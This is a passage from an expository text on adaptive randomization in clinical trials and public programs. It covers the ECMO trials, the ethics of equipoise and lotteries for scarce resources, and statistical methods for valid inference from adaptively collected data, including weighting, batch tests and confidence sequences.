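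Berry also argued that the existing evidence favored ECMO so strongly that it was unethical to randomize any baby to conventional treatment. Some of Ware's colleagues, however, wanted randomization to continue after the fourth death. Ware calculated that someone who began with an open mind would by then have seen a 1 percent probability that ECMO was worse and an 89 percent probability that it was better. He found it difficult to defend further randomization on those figures. He also preferred a sudden switch to a gradual one, because a gradual switch creates a long period in which an occasional patient gets what looks like the worse treatment.

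A much larger British trial settled the question by splitting babies evenly between the two treatments. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996) reports on 185 babies from 55 hospitals, enrolled between 1993 and 1995, who were assigned either to referral to an ECMO center or to continued conventional care. Of the 93 babies assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care. The steering committee stopped recruitment early on the advice of an independent committee monitoring the data. If the conventional group had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 24 more babies would have lived.

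In *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, Elbourne, Field and Mugford (2002) pooled these three trials with a small fourth one and estimated that ECMO cut the risk of death before discharge by 56 percent. Most of the evidence came from the British trial, and the reviewers noted that the unusual designs of two of the American trials made them hard to interpret.

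The Michigan rule had therefore picked the right treatment. It assigned only one baby to the worse treatment, but it produced too little evidence to persuade other hospitals, and 58 babies later died on conventional treatment in the Boston and British trials. An evenly split trial of 12 babies might not have persuaded those hospitals either. Still, a count of the people a trial spares should also account for those who enter the next trial because the first was inconclusive.

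### Equipoise and the order of arrival

The case for shifting the odds is that the people in a trial matter as well as those who come after it. An even split gives half of the participants the worse treatment until the trial stops, however clear the results become. Legocki, Meurer and colleagues (2015) surveyed 53 trial experts for *Clinical trialist perspectives on the ethics of adaptive clinical trials*. Most clinicians and consultant statisticians thought that adaptive designs probably or definitely had ethical advantages for patients, but the five academic biostatisticians were less convinced. The survey covered several kinds of adaptive design, and about ten of the respondents were investigators on the project behind the survey, which was developing adaptive trials.

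Doctors usually justify randomizing patients by equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Benjamin Freedman, whom Ware cites, argued in 1987 that the uncertainty that matters is disagreement among experts. An individual doctor may therefore have a preference and still enroll patients. On this view, a trial can continue while its own results favor one treatment, as long as those results would not yet convince the profession.

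If the early results are too weak to change an informed doctor's mind, they seem too weak to change a patient's odds. But if they are strong enough to justify odds of ten to one, it is hard to explain to the one patient in eleven who gets the apparently worse treatment why the odds were not higher still. In *Are Outcome-Adaptive Allocation Trials Ethical?* (2015), Hey and Kimmelman reject the claim that shifting the odds is ethically better in two-arm trials and early-phase research. They argue that an even split wrongs nobody while experts remain divided, so shifting the odds does not correct any wrong.

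The dilemma is weaker because evidence comes in degrees. A patient who hears that one treatment has a 70 percent chance of being better will usually want that one, even though no panel of experts would call the matter settled. Splitting patients evenly between the treatments means overriding this reasonable preference to get a clearer answer. That may be the right decision, but it still disadvantages the patient, even when experts disagree about which treatment is better.

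Legocki and colleagues also report the objection that it is unjust for people who enroll late to get better treatment than those who enroll early. The first patients in an adaptive trial start at even odds, so they are no worse off than they would be under an even split. Their complaint is that they took part on the same terms as later patients and helped to improve those patients' odds. In most trials the order of arrival depends on when people fall ill, but a job seeker can sometimes delay applying. If applicants learn that the odds improve over time, those who can wait have a reason to, which leaves the early rounds to people who are desperate or badly informed.

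### Power, bad luck and changes over time

Uneven odds can reduce a trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference between treatments. Proschan and Evans compare ten patients split five and five with ten split nine and one. The variance of the estimated difference, which measures its imprecision, is proportional to 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4 for the even split and 1/9 + 1/1 = 1.11 for the uneven one. The uneven trial therefore needs about 2.8 times as many patients to be equally precise.

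An even split is not always the most informative one, however. For outcomes such as survival or death, Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, give the share of patients on the new treatment that maximizes power:

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

Here *p₁* is the success rate of the new treatment and *p₀* that of the control. If the rates are 35 and 20 percent, the most informative trial gives 54 percent of people the new treatment. If they are 90 and 70 percent, it gives only 40 percent the new treatment, so most people get the worse one. Giving more people the better treatment can therefore make a trial more or less informative, depending on how often the treatments succeed.

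Korn and Freidlin (2011) made the best-known attack on response-adaptive randomization in *Outcome-Adaptive Randomization*. They simulated trials of a new treatment against a control and found that adapting the odds had no benefit over an even split. They recommended fixed odds of two to one in favor of the new treatment if patients would enroll much faster for a better chance of getting it. Donald Berry replied in an editorial that adaptive odds had more to offer in trials with several treatments. Korn and Freidlin then simulated a trial with four arms. Proschan and Evans report that with adaptive odds, a slightly higher proportion of patients responded to treatment, but the trial needed more patients and had more failures in total.

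Zhu, Rosenberger and Hu wrote another reply in 2011 but missed the journal's deadline for letters. It appeared in *A historical note* (Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026). They objected that Korn and Freidlin had drawn conclusions about all adaptive rules after testing only one, Thall and Wathen's moderated version of Thompson sampling. They simulated that rule alongside one by Hu and Zhang designed to produce a milder imbalance, and adjusted the size of each trial so that it had 80 percent power. The table gives their results for success rates of 20 percent on the control and 35 percent on the new treatment. The last column is calculated from their figures.

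| Assignment rule | Patients needed | Share on control | Expected failures | Failures per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 219 | 50% | 159 | 72.6 |
| Fixed two to one | 240 | 33% | 168 | 70.0 |
| Thall and Wathen | 218 | 32% | 152 | 69.7 |
| Hu and Zhang | 210 | 43% | 150 | 71.4 |

Zhu and colleagues stress that the Hu and Zhang rule led to nine fewer failures than an even split. But it also enrolled nine fewer patients, who would still have been ill. Either treatment would have failed for six or seven of them outside the trial, so better allocation accounts for only two or three of the nine avoided failures. The Thall and Wathen rule did more for each patient, although Korn and Freidlin had found it useless.

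A public agency cannot reduce the number of people who need its help by designing a smaller trial, so the relevant figure is failures per person. By that measure, the best rule in the table prevents about three failures per hundred people. Lee, Chen and Yin (2012) drew the same distinction in *Worth Adapting?*, finding that an even split usually needs fewer patients while adaptive odds give a higher overall response rate.

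In a commentary published with the 2011 reply, Sofia Villar lists assumptions behind Korn and Freidlin's result, including that the trials could not stop early and that the new treatment was never worse than the control. Proschan and Evans nevertheless cite the result as showing that adaptive trials can grow so large that more patients end up on the worse treatment. That did not happen in simulations by Zhu and colleagues, where the Thall and Wathen rule put about 69 patients on the control, compared with about 110 under an even split. Neither set of simulations supports a general conclusion, because the outcome depends on the rule, the success rates and the certainty the trial must reach.

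Adaptive odds can also shift toward the worse option after a few unlucky early results. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of 200 patients comparing two treatments with success rates of 25 and 35 percent. In about 14 percent of trials, Thompson sampling gave the worse treatment to over 20 more patients than the better one. Coin tosses did so in about 7 percent of trials, and several more cautious adaptive rules did so in 1 percent or less. The risk was much smaller in larger trials and when the treatments differed more. When the better treatment's success rate exceeded about 40 percent, coin tosses were more likely than any adaptive rule tested to produce such an imbalance.

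Changes over time are a harder problem. Suppose an employment office splits its first 100 applicants evenly between programs A and B, and early results happen to favor A slightly. The office then sends 90 of the next 100 to A. Meanwhile, an improving economy raises the share of people who find work from 20 to 40 percent in both programs. Overall, A places 46 of its 140 people, or 33 percent, and B places 14 of its 60, or 23 percent. The programs are equally effective, but A looks ten points better because more of its people enrolled after the economy improved. Comparing A and B separately within each group of 100 would remove the error but give a much less precise answer.

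Proschan and Evans give a possible example from I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial. In one comparison, 57 percent of patients on the new drug had tumors positive for a protein called HER2, against 28 percent of the control patients, an imbalance that would be very unusual with fixed odds. But I-SPY 2 set different odds for different tumor types, which could have produced the imbalance without any change over time. Proschan and Evans also warn that a run of assignments to one arm reveals the results to staff, who may then delay enrolling certain patients until the odds are more favorable. Caseworkers who can see which program the system is currently more likely to assign could delay applicants in the same way.

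### How often trials use it

The editorial *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three recent reviews that counted trials using this method. Wilson and co-authors found 65 trials and report that the design cut the required number of patients by 22 percent. Mei and co-authors looked only for trials from 2015 to 2024 that used the method to give more patients the better treatment, and found 19. Sverdlov and co-authors found 39 completed and ongoing trials in a commercial database of regulatory documents. Some of these trials supplied pivotal evidence for approved drugs, including lecanemab for early Alzheimer's disease.

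The 22 percent saving does not show what shifting the odds would save in a typical trial. Researchers choose adaptive designs where they expect them to work well, and many trials combine them with other features that reduce the number of patients needed, such as early stopping or dropping weak treatments. So the saving does not necessarily contradict the simulations in which adaptive trials needed as many patients as evenly split ones, or more.

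Wilson and co-authors also found that 71 percent of the trials did not clearly report the statistical method they used to randomize patients. Readers of those reports could not work out a given patient's chance of receiving each treatment or check that the researchers had followed their own rule. These gaps occurred even though clinical trials have protocols, ethics boards and specialist journals, so a public agency with none of these is unlikely to keep better records unless someone requires it to.

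Practical advice has become more specific since the early debate. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials* (2025) suggests fixed or tightly restricted odds for trials with two arms. For trials that compare several treatments with a common control, it suggests giving the control a fixed, relatively high share of participants and adapting the odds among the other arms. An agency that tests several kinds of help against its usual service could do the same, which would protect the comparison it most needs, between each kind of help and the usual service.

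### When there is not enough for everyone

Most of the argument over the ECMO trials was about which treatment each baby should get, but the Harvard doctors also faced shortages. Ware reports that five eligible babies never entered the trial, three because no trained staff were available and two because every ECMO machine was in use. Two of the five died. Public programs routinely face shortages too, so some people go without regardless of the evidence.

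Suppose 1,000 people apply for 300 training places. An equal lottery gives each applicant a 30 percent chance. Justifying it doesn't require equipoise, or uncertainty about whether the training works, because the office must turn away 700 people even if everyone knows that it does. Scarcity answers the main objection to randomizing, but it makes odds that change as the system learns harder to defend. In a trial, better odds for one patient need not worsen another's, whereas here raising one applicant's chance lowers someone else's.

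The defense also depends on what the system learns. It may learn that one course works better than another and move everyone toward that course. Applicants who arrive in the same week then have the same odds, and only earlier applicants have a complaint. It may instead learn which applicants gain most from a place and favor people like them. Two people who apply on the same day with the same need then have different odds because of how earlier applicants fared. The medical debate has focused on choosing between treatments, so it offers little guidance on this second case.

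How much a program gains by giving up an equal lottery depends on how much the benefit of a place varies between people. Suppose the 1,000 applicants for 300 places form two groups of 500, and a place raises the chance of finding work by 10 percentage points in the first group and 6 in the second. An equal lottery produces 24 extra jobs on average. Giving every place to the first group produces 30 but leaves the second group with no chance of a place. Giving the first group twice the chance of a place, 40 percent against 20, produces 26.

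These gains shrink if the office may have the two groups the wrong way round. If the chance of that is 30 percent, giving every place to the apparently better group would produce only 26.4 extra jobs on average. More than half of the advantage over an equal lottery would be gone, and one group would still get no places.

### The case for a lottery

The philosopher John Broome gives the best-known defense of lotteries in *Fairness* (1990). He separates the reasons for giving someone a good into claims, which are duties owed to that person, and other reasons, such as the benefit to society. He argues that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When several people have equal claims to a good that cannot be divided, someone must go without, but an equal chance gives each claim a kind of substitute satisfaction. When claims are unequal, a weighted lottery can give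 the person with the stronger claim a better chance without ignoring the weaker claim.

Broome illustrates the distinction with a mission so dangerous that whoever goes will probably die. One candidate has talents that would help the mission succeed but would not help her survive. Her talents are a good reason to send her, but they do not weaken her claim to stay at home, so choosing her without a lottery is unfair to her. Broome accepts that other reasons can outweigh fairness, so it may be right to send her anyway.

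Much then depends on whether a person's predicted benefit strengthens their claim to the resource. In medicine it often seems to, since a patient whom a drug cannot help has little claim to it. The case of job seekers is less clear. If people with little schooling gain less from a training course, an employment office has a reason to prefer others, but the low prediction may result from the same disadvantages that give these people a claim to help. A system that maximizes the number of jobs found counts only the benefit, so officials who want claims to count as well have to write them into the rule.

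David Wasserman's *Let Them Eat Chances* (1996) criticizes the idea that a chance at a good is itself a share of that good. The person who loses the draw gets no training or medicine, and it is doubtful that having had a 30 percent chance satisfies any part of their claim. Peter Stone's *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) avoids this difficulty by defending lotteries on the ground that they keep bad reasons, such as favoritism or prejudice, out of the decision. This defense supports a lottery only when no good reasons for choosing remain, so it gives less protection to someone with a slightly weaker claim.

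Doctors had to apply these ideas in 2020, when hospitals had too little remdesivir, an antiviral drug, for all their Covid-19 patients. In *A Proposed Lottery System to Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Medications* (2020), White and Angus argued for random allocation because it would be fair and because researchers could then compare patients who got the drug with those who did not. A related policy from the University of Pittsburgh used a weighted lottery, which gave better odds to essential workers and people from disadvantaged neighborhoods and worse odds to patients who were likely to die soon of other causes.

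Suppose a hospital uses a weighted lottery to allocate 30 courses of a drug among 100 patients. Forty patients have priority and a weight of 1.5, and the other 60 have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 120, so each unit of weight gives a patient a 30/120, or 25 percent, chance of getting the drug. Priority patients therefore have a 37.5 percent chance, and the others have a 25 percent chance.

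Weights like these can be criticized. No principle shows that essential work deserves one and a half times the chance, a neighborhood is a crude measure of a person's disadvantage, and a lottery may give the drug to someone who would have recovered without it. But a hospital can state the weights in advance and defend them in public, and they stay the same until someone decides to change them. Learned odds, by contrast, change whenever new results come in, and the reasons for them are statistical.

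In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Jain, Creel and Wilson extend the argument to allocations based on predictions. Officials often rank people by a predicted score and serve them from the top until the resource runs out. The person just below the cutoff gets nothing, although the model could easily have scored them higher with slightly different training data. If many institutions use similar models, the same people may be turned down by all of them. Jain and colleagues propose giving each person a chance of receiving the resource that reflects the strength of their claim and the uncertainty of the predictions.

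One objection to randomizing is that even an uncertain prediction carries some information, so randomizing lowers the average benefit. In the training example, an equal lottery led to 2.4 fewer jobs even when the office had a 30 percent chance of being wrong. It is also hard to tell a person with an urgent need that they lost to someone with a weaker case because of a random number. The argument for randomizing is therefore strongest near the cutoff, where the scores barely distinguish people, and weakest where needs differ greatly and officials can measure them well.

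### Learned odds as a weighted lottery

Thompson sampling resembles a weighted lottery, but its weights reflect how likely each option is to be the best, not the strength of anyone's claim. Suppose a very large body of results shows that a place helps one group half a percentage point more than another, with a 95 percent probability that the first group does benefit more. Distributing places by that probability would give the first group 19 places for every one the second got, although the difference in benefit would hardly matter to anyone.

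A probability floor prevents total exclusion, but its size should depend on its purpose. The job-search experiment in Jordan gave each option at least a 5 percent chance so that learning could continue. A floor meant to respect people's claims might have to be much higher, and it should not fall merely because the system has learned enough. Both purposes are reasons to give people with low scores some chance, so an agency can serve both by using the higher floor.

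When the choice is between treatments, however, a floor creates the situation Ware wanted to avoid, in which a few people get an option that officials believe is worse. The Harvard doctors stopped randomizing after four deaths because the next baby's life might depend on the draw. An employment office that keeps sending a few people to a slightly weaker course does less harm, and the labor market may change so that the weaker course becomes the better one. An agency can decide before it starts what level of harm or certainty will make it stop assigning people to the apparently worse option.

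An agency can also help some of the people who arrived early. The evidence came too late for the babies who died on conventional treatment, but a job seeker who got the less effective course, or no place at all, may still be looking for work when the results come in. The office could offer that person priority in the next round, so that some of the benefit of learning goes to the people who made it possible.

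## Drawing valid conclusions from data the system chose to collect

An agency that shifts the odds toward whatever seems to work will also want to report how well each option worked. The obvious measure is the share of people given an option who succeeded. In an ordinary randomized trial this share is unbiased, meaning that errors above and below the true rate would cancel out over many repetitions of the trial. The errors no longer cancel in adaptively collected data, where earlier results influenced which observations the system gathered later. The usual margins of error can also be wrong.

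### Why a simple average comes out too low

An example with three people shows the problem. Suppose training programs A and B each get half of their participants into work. An office sends the first person to A and the second to B. It sends the third to whichever program has the better result so far, or tosses a coin if they are tied. The first two results have four equally likely combinations.

| First result in A | First result in B | Third person goes to | Success rate recorded for A, on average |
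|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | A | 75% |
| Failure | Success | B | 0% |
| Success | Success | A or B, by coin toss | 87.5% |
| Failure | Failure | A or B, by coin toss | 12.5% |

In the first row, A has one success and gets a second participant, who succeeds half the time. Its recorded rate is then 100 or 50 percent, which averages 75 percent. In the third row, A's rate averages 75 percent if the coin toss gives it a second participant and stays at 100 percent if not. Across the four rows, A's recorded rate averages 43.75 percent, although its true success rate is 50 percent. The same is true of B.

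A usually gets another participant after a lucky start, and that person's result tends to pull the average back toward the true success rate. After an unlucky start, A often gets nobody else, so its average stays too low. The individual results are sound, so if thousands of offices repeated the exercise and pooled all their participants in A, half of those participants would have succeeded. But each office has only its own average, and most averages based on a single participant come from an unlucky start.

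Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this happens under a wide range of rules, including epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling. It is enough that a better record never makes an option less likely to be chosen, and that the record of an option the system passes over does not affect its choice among the others. In the three-person example, if ties go to A instead of to a coin toss, A's bias is

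$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_A(1-\mu_A)\,\mu_B$$

where μ_A and μ_B are the true success rates. With both at 0.5, the bias is −0.0625, the same as with the coin.

### Weighting each result by its chance

Inverse-probability weighting, which the designers of Greece's border-testing system used to estimate what random testing would have found, can remove this bias. It counts each observation in proportion to one divided by the chance that the system would collect it. For person *t* and option *w*, the weighted result is

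$$\hat\Gamma_t(w) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{W_t = w\}}{e_t(w)}\,Y_t$$

Y_t is 1 if the person succeeded and 0 if not, and e_t(w) is the probability of assigning that person to option *w*. The term in braces is 1 if the person got that option and 0 otherwise. If a fair coin toss decides between A and B, a success in A counts as 2, because it also represents a similar person whom the coin would have sent to B.

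The method fails for the third person in the example. When A is ahead, its probability is 1 and the weighted result averages 0.5. When the programs are level, the weighted result is 2 for a quarter of people and 0 for the rest, so the average is again 0.5. When B is ahead, A's probability is 0, so there is no result to weight and the office records 0. These cases occur with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter, so the expected estimate is 0.375, which is further from the truth than the simple average.

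A probability floor solves this problem. If the program that is behind keeps a 10 percent chance of getting the third person, the weighted result averages 0.5 in all three cases. But the floor increases variance, because a success in A while A is behind counts as 10.

| Minimum chance for each program | Expected estimate for A | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.375 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 12.88 |
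| 10% | 0.5 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.03 |
| 50% (always a coin toss) | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A very low floor makes the estimate unbiased but almost useless. A floor without weighting also helps little. In the example, a 10 percent floor would raise the simple average only from 0.4375 to 0.45.

The agency has to store the assignment probabilities when it makes each decision. It cannot work them out from the final totals, because the chance of getting option A may have been 90 percent one week and 10 percent the next. Running the rule again later may not recover them either. If the agency has since corrected a wrong result, the rule will produce the probabilities it should have used instead of the ones it did use. Some methods also need the probabilities of the options a person did not get, so the record should cover every option.

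The usual program for Thompson sampling makes its random draws without calculating the probability of the resulting choice. The agency can estimate that probability by repeating the draws several thousand times for each applicant. An upper-confidence-bound rule has no useful probabilities to store, since each option's chance of being chosen is either zero or one. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) point out in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* that inverse-probability weighting cannot be used directly with such rules.

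### Why the usual margin of error fails

A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 percent of repeated experiments. The usual formula assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve whose spread the analyst can predict. When early results determine how much data each option gets, the spread depends on those results too.

*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two equally good options. The experiment assigns people evenly for the first half, then sends 90 percent of the rest to whichever option is ahead. The simple average is biased downward, as in the three-person example. Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias, but the variance of each weighted result in the second half is about 1.1 if the option happened to be ahead and 10 if it happened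 to be behind. The estimates therefore follow a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one, and a standard confidence interval fits neither.

More data may not solve this problem. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, prove that when two options are equally good, the share of people that common bandit algorithms assign to each one does not settle on a fixed value, however large the batches become. Ordinary confidence intervals fail in this case, and also when the options are merely close. Van den Akker, Werker and Zhou (2025), in *Valid Post-Contextual Bandit Inference*, attribute the failure to these unpredictable shares, not just to a shortage of data on weak options. The standard formulas therefore remain invalid even under exploration sampling, which deliberately assigns more people to the leading option's rivals.

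Ordinary methods work in some adaptive experiments. If one option is clearly best, the share of people assigned to each option eventually settles and the early adjustments stop mattering. Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, also consider an experiment that changes its assignment odds only once, after a test phase. The simple average behaves normally if the test phase is a tiny part of a long experiment, but not if it is half of the experiment. An agency rarely knows beforehand how large the differences between its options are, so it cannot count on ordinary methods working.

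### How large the errors can be

In *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, Williams, Nogas and colleagues (2021) used Thompson sampling to choose among explanations and hints for students in three university courses, then simulated similar experiments to see how far an analyst could trust the results. When two options were equally good, a standard test with an intended false positive rate of 5 percent wrongly found a difference up to 13 percent of the time. When the true success rates were 45 and 55 percent, the chance of detecting the difference fell from 80 percent with equal-probability assignment to 56 percent with Thompson sampling.

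Inverse-probability weighting reduced the bias in these simulations but hardly improved the test. The researchers also compared the observed difference with those that Thompson sampling produces when the options are equal. This brought false positives back to 5 percent, but the test then detected the real difference only 17 percent of the time. Even when two options are equal, Thompson sampling often assigns few people to one of them and leaves it with a low average, so a real difference has to be large for the test to detect it.

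*Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) found similar problems in later simulations. When the treatments were equal, the estimated difference between them was unbiased, but the intervals still missed the true value too often. The three-person example shows how both can happen. A and B are underestimated by the same amount on average, so the errors cancel in the average difference, but they may be very unequal in any single experiment. Giving more initial weight to the possibility that the treatments were equal reduced the errors somewhat.

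Wang and colleagues' results suggest that upper-confidence-bound rules distort averages less. They calculated the bias relative to the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For two equally good options with success rates near 50 percent, their formula gives a bias of about 0.07 standard errors after 1,000 decisions and 0.05 after a million. A bias this small would seldom change a conclusion. A rule that explores more would reduce it further but have higher regret.

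Adaptive assignment can lower or raise a trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference between treatments. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies from health research and biostatistics. In one simulated trial of 116 people, an aggressive bandit rule gave 87.9 percent of them the better treatment, but power was only 23.7 percent, compared with 90 percent under an even split. In another, with 600 people, an adaptive design gave 58.4 percent of them the better treatment and raised power from 74.2 to 85 percent. That design used patients' characteristics both to set the odds of receiving each treatment and to analyze the results, and it shifted those odds much less than the bandit rule did.

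Song and colleagues examined 36 studies and found that 26 of the 32 for which power was relevant had measured it. Only 8 of 35 had measured bias, and only 5 of 12 had checked how often their intervals contained the true value. An agency needs both of these measures if it publishes the size of a program's effect. Only five of the 36 studies reported on actual trials, trial designs or working systems, and one of those five covered Greece's border testing.

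### Adaptively weighted estimates

The remedy that Hadad and colleagues propose has two parts. The first improves each weighted result by starting from a prediction and using the observed result only to correct it:

$$\hat\Gamma_t(w) = \hat m_t(w) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{W_t = w\}}{e_t(w)}\left(Y_t - \hat m_t(w)\right)$$

Here m̂_t(w) is the success rate predicted for option *w* from earlier people's results. If the prediction is 0.5 and a person who had a 10 percent chance of getting the option gets it and succeeds, the score is 0.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.5. Under plain weighting it would be 10. A bad prediction makes the estimate less precise but does not bias the score. In the three-person example with a 10 percent floor, a prediction of 0.5 would cut the variance from 1.64 to 0.94.

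The second part averages the scores with weights h_t, chosen to keep the total variance predictable:

$$\hat Q(w) = \frac{\sum_t h_t(w)\,\hat\Gamma_t(w)}{\sum_t h_t(w)}, \qquad h_t(w) = \sqrt{e_t(w)/T}$$

*T* is the total number of people. A result that the system had only a 10 percent chance of collecting now counts in proportion to 1/√0.1, or about 3.2, instead of 10. Every person contributes about equally to the variance, whichever option happened to lead, so the estimate approaches a bell curve. The analyst can then use an ordinary 95 percent interval,

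$$\hat Q(w) \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t h_t^2(w)\left(\hat\Gamma_t(w) - \hat Q(w)\right)^2}}{\sum_t h_t(w)}$$

These weights introduce a small bias, which disappears as the experiment grows. The agency must know every assignment probability, and none may be zero. The probabilities can fall over time, but they must fall more slowly than 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of people assigned so far. A rule that abandons an option after a few bad results breaks this condition, and reweighting cannot correct the estimate.

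Hadad and colleagues tested the method on simulated experiments with three options and up to 100,000 people. When the options differed greatly, only about 50 people got the worst one, yet the method's confidence intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should. Ordinary intervals around the simple average missed the true value far too often when the options were equal or close. A second set of weights, designed for Thompson sampling, further reduces the influence of improbable observations and gave narrower intervals.

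Comparing two options is harder when the system has three or more. Van den Akker and colleagues show that the usual comparison of two adaptively weighted averages can be invalid in this case, because a third option's results also affect how many people the system assigns to the first two. They propose a test that weights the difference between the two options directly. The test is valid in large samples as long as every assignment probability stays above a fixed floor, a stricter condition than Hadad and colleagues require.

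Researchers are also trying to make the intervals narrower. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025) reports that its method reduced interval width and estimation error by up to 50 percent compared with existing methods. The reductions were largest for quantities the experiment was not designed to measure, such as the success rate of an option it had mostly stopped assigning.

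### Testing one batch at a time

An agency that decides in batches can use a simpler method. Within one batch the odds are fixed, so comparing A and B there is like analyzing an ordinary randomized trial. Zhang and colleagues calculate the difference separately in each batch, scale it by its own precision and add up the results:

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\frac{N_{A,t}\,N_{B,t}}{n\,\sigma^2}}\;\hat\Delta_t$$

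Here *T* is the number of batches, *n* is the number of people in each batch, N_{A,t} and N_{B,t} are the numbers of people who got programs A and B in batch *t*, Δ̂_t is the difference between the two groups' average results in that batch, and σ is the standard deviation of individual results. If the programs are equally good, Z falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5 percent of the time.

Suppose an office assigns two batches of 400 people each, and A leads by 10 percentage points in both. The office splits the first batch evenly and the second 360 to 40. With σ at 0.5, the first batch contributes 10 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 2 and the second contributes 6 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 1.2. Z is (2 + 1.2)/√2, or about 2.26, just enough to count as evidence of a difference. If both batches had been split evenly, Z would have been about 2.83.

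The batch-wise test needs large batches and a floor on the assignment probabilities. Zhang and colleagues simulated experiments with only 25 people per batch. With up to about 300 people in total, the batch-wise test controlled false positives better than adaptive weighting did. With more than 500, adaptive weighting was also reliable and slightly more powerful. When overall success rates changed over time, only the batch-wise test kept its false-positive rate at the intended level.

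A more cautious analyst could use only the last batch, since its results did not influence any assignment in the experiment. This discards the earlier data, but *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2023) develops ways to recover some of the information in it.

### Rerunning the assignment rule

A randomization test uses the assignment rule itself to judge whether a difference could be due to chance. If programs A and B have the same effect on everyone, each applicant would have had the same result in either one. The analyst can therefore keep the applicants and their results in the original order, run the rule again from the start with new random draws, and record the difference between the programs each time. After *m* reruns, the *p*-value is

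$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reruns with a difference at least as large as the real one}}{1 + m}$$

If 300 of 9,999 reruns produce a difference as large as the real one, *p* is 301/10,000, or about 3 percent. The test doesn't rely on a bell curve, so it is valid for an experiment of any size.

Simply rerunning the rule does not always work. If the rule is deterministic, each rerun produces the same assignments. If a third program has a different effect, the analyst cannot move people into or out of it without knowing what their results would have been. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (Nair and Janson, 2023) handles both cases by reshuffling only the people who got program A or B, then weighting each reshuffle by how likely the rule would have been to produce it. The method can also test whether results have drifted over time. It requires the complete rule, so an agency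 that buys its system from a vendor needs a contract that gives it access to every version.

### Intervals that allow repeated checks

Officials seldom wait until an experiment is over to look at the results. Even with an even lottery, checking an ordinary test at five equally spaced points and stopping at the first positive result raises the chance of a false alarm from 5 to about 14 percent. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that allows for this. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, define it by the condition

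$$P\left(\theta \in [L_t, U_t] \text{ for every } t\right) \ge 1-\alpha$$

θ is the true value, and L_t and U_t are the ends of the interval after *t* people. With α at 5 percent, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every interval in the series contains the true value. Officials can therefore look whenever they like and stop whenever they like.

A crude way to build such a sequence is to divide the 5 percent among the checks, allowing an error rate of 5/(*k*(*k* + 1)) percent at check *k*. These allowances never add up to more than 5 percent. At the tenth check the allowance is 0.045 percent, so the interval extends about 3.5 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. Modern methods give narrower intervals, but they are still wider than those for a single analysis.

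The method of Waudby-Smith and colleagues requires results that fall within known limits, such as 0 and 1, and a positive probability of assignment to every option evaluated. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) studies a design that mixes an adaptive rule with random assignment, which gives every option a positive probability even if the adaptive rule is deterministic. The method extends to batches and to more than two options. For an agency that has already run a deterministic rule without random assignment, Hadad and colleagues note that confidence sequences for the simple average are still available, although they are often wide.

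### Drift, delay and interference

The methods make different assumptions about changing conditions and need different records.

| Method | Records needed | Changing conditions | When officials can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive weighting | Every option's probability for every person | Assumes none | Once, on a date fixed in advance |
| Batch-wise test | Batch, option and result for every person | Overall success rates may change between batches | After a fixed number of batches |
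| Randomization test | The full rule and the data it used at each decision | Overall success rates may change | Once, after a fixed number of people |
| Confidence sequence | Probability of the option each person got | Allowed if earlier assignments did not cause the change | At any time |

An economy that improves for everyone creates fewer problems for a batch-wise test than for adaptive weighting. But if the difference between two programs also changes, an average over the past year may be a poor guide to which one works better now. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that measuring current effects requires an agency to keep trying every option, even when the same one is always best. Without drift, halving the width of the interval roughly quadruples the extra regret. With steady drift that is large compared with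 the width of the interval, halving it multiplies the extra regret by about eight, because old results lose their value.

Some drift comes from changes in who applies. Most of the theory treats applicants as independent draws from one unchanging population. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) drops this assumption and relies on the known randomization, so its results also apply to a program whose early applicants differ from its later ones.

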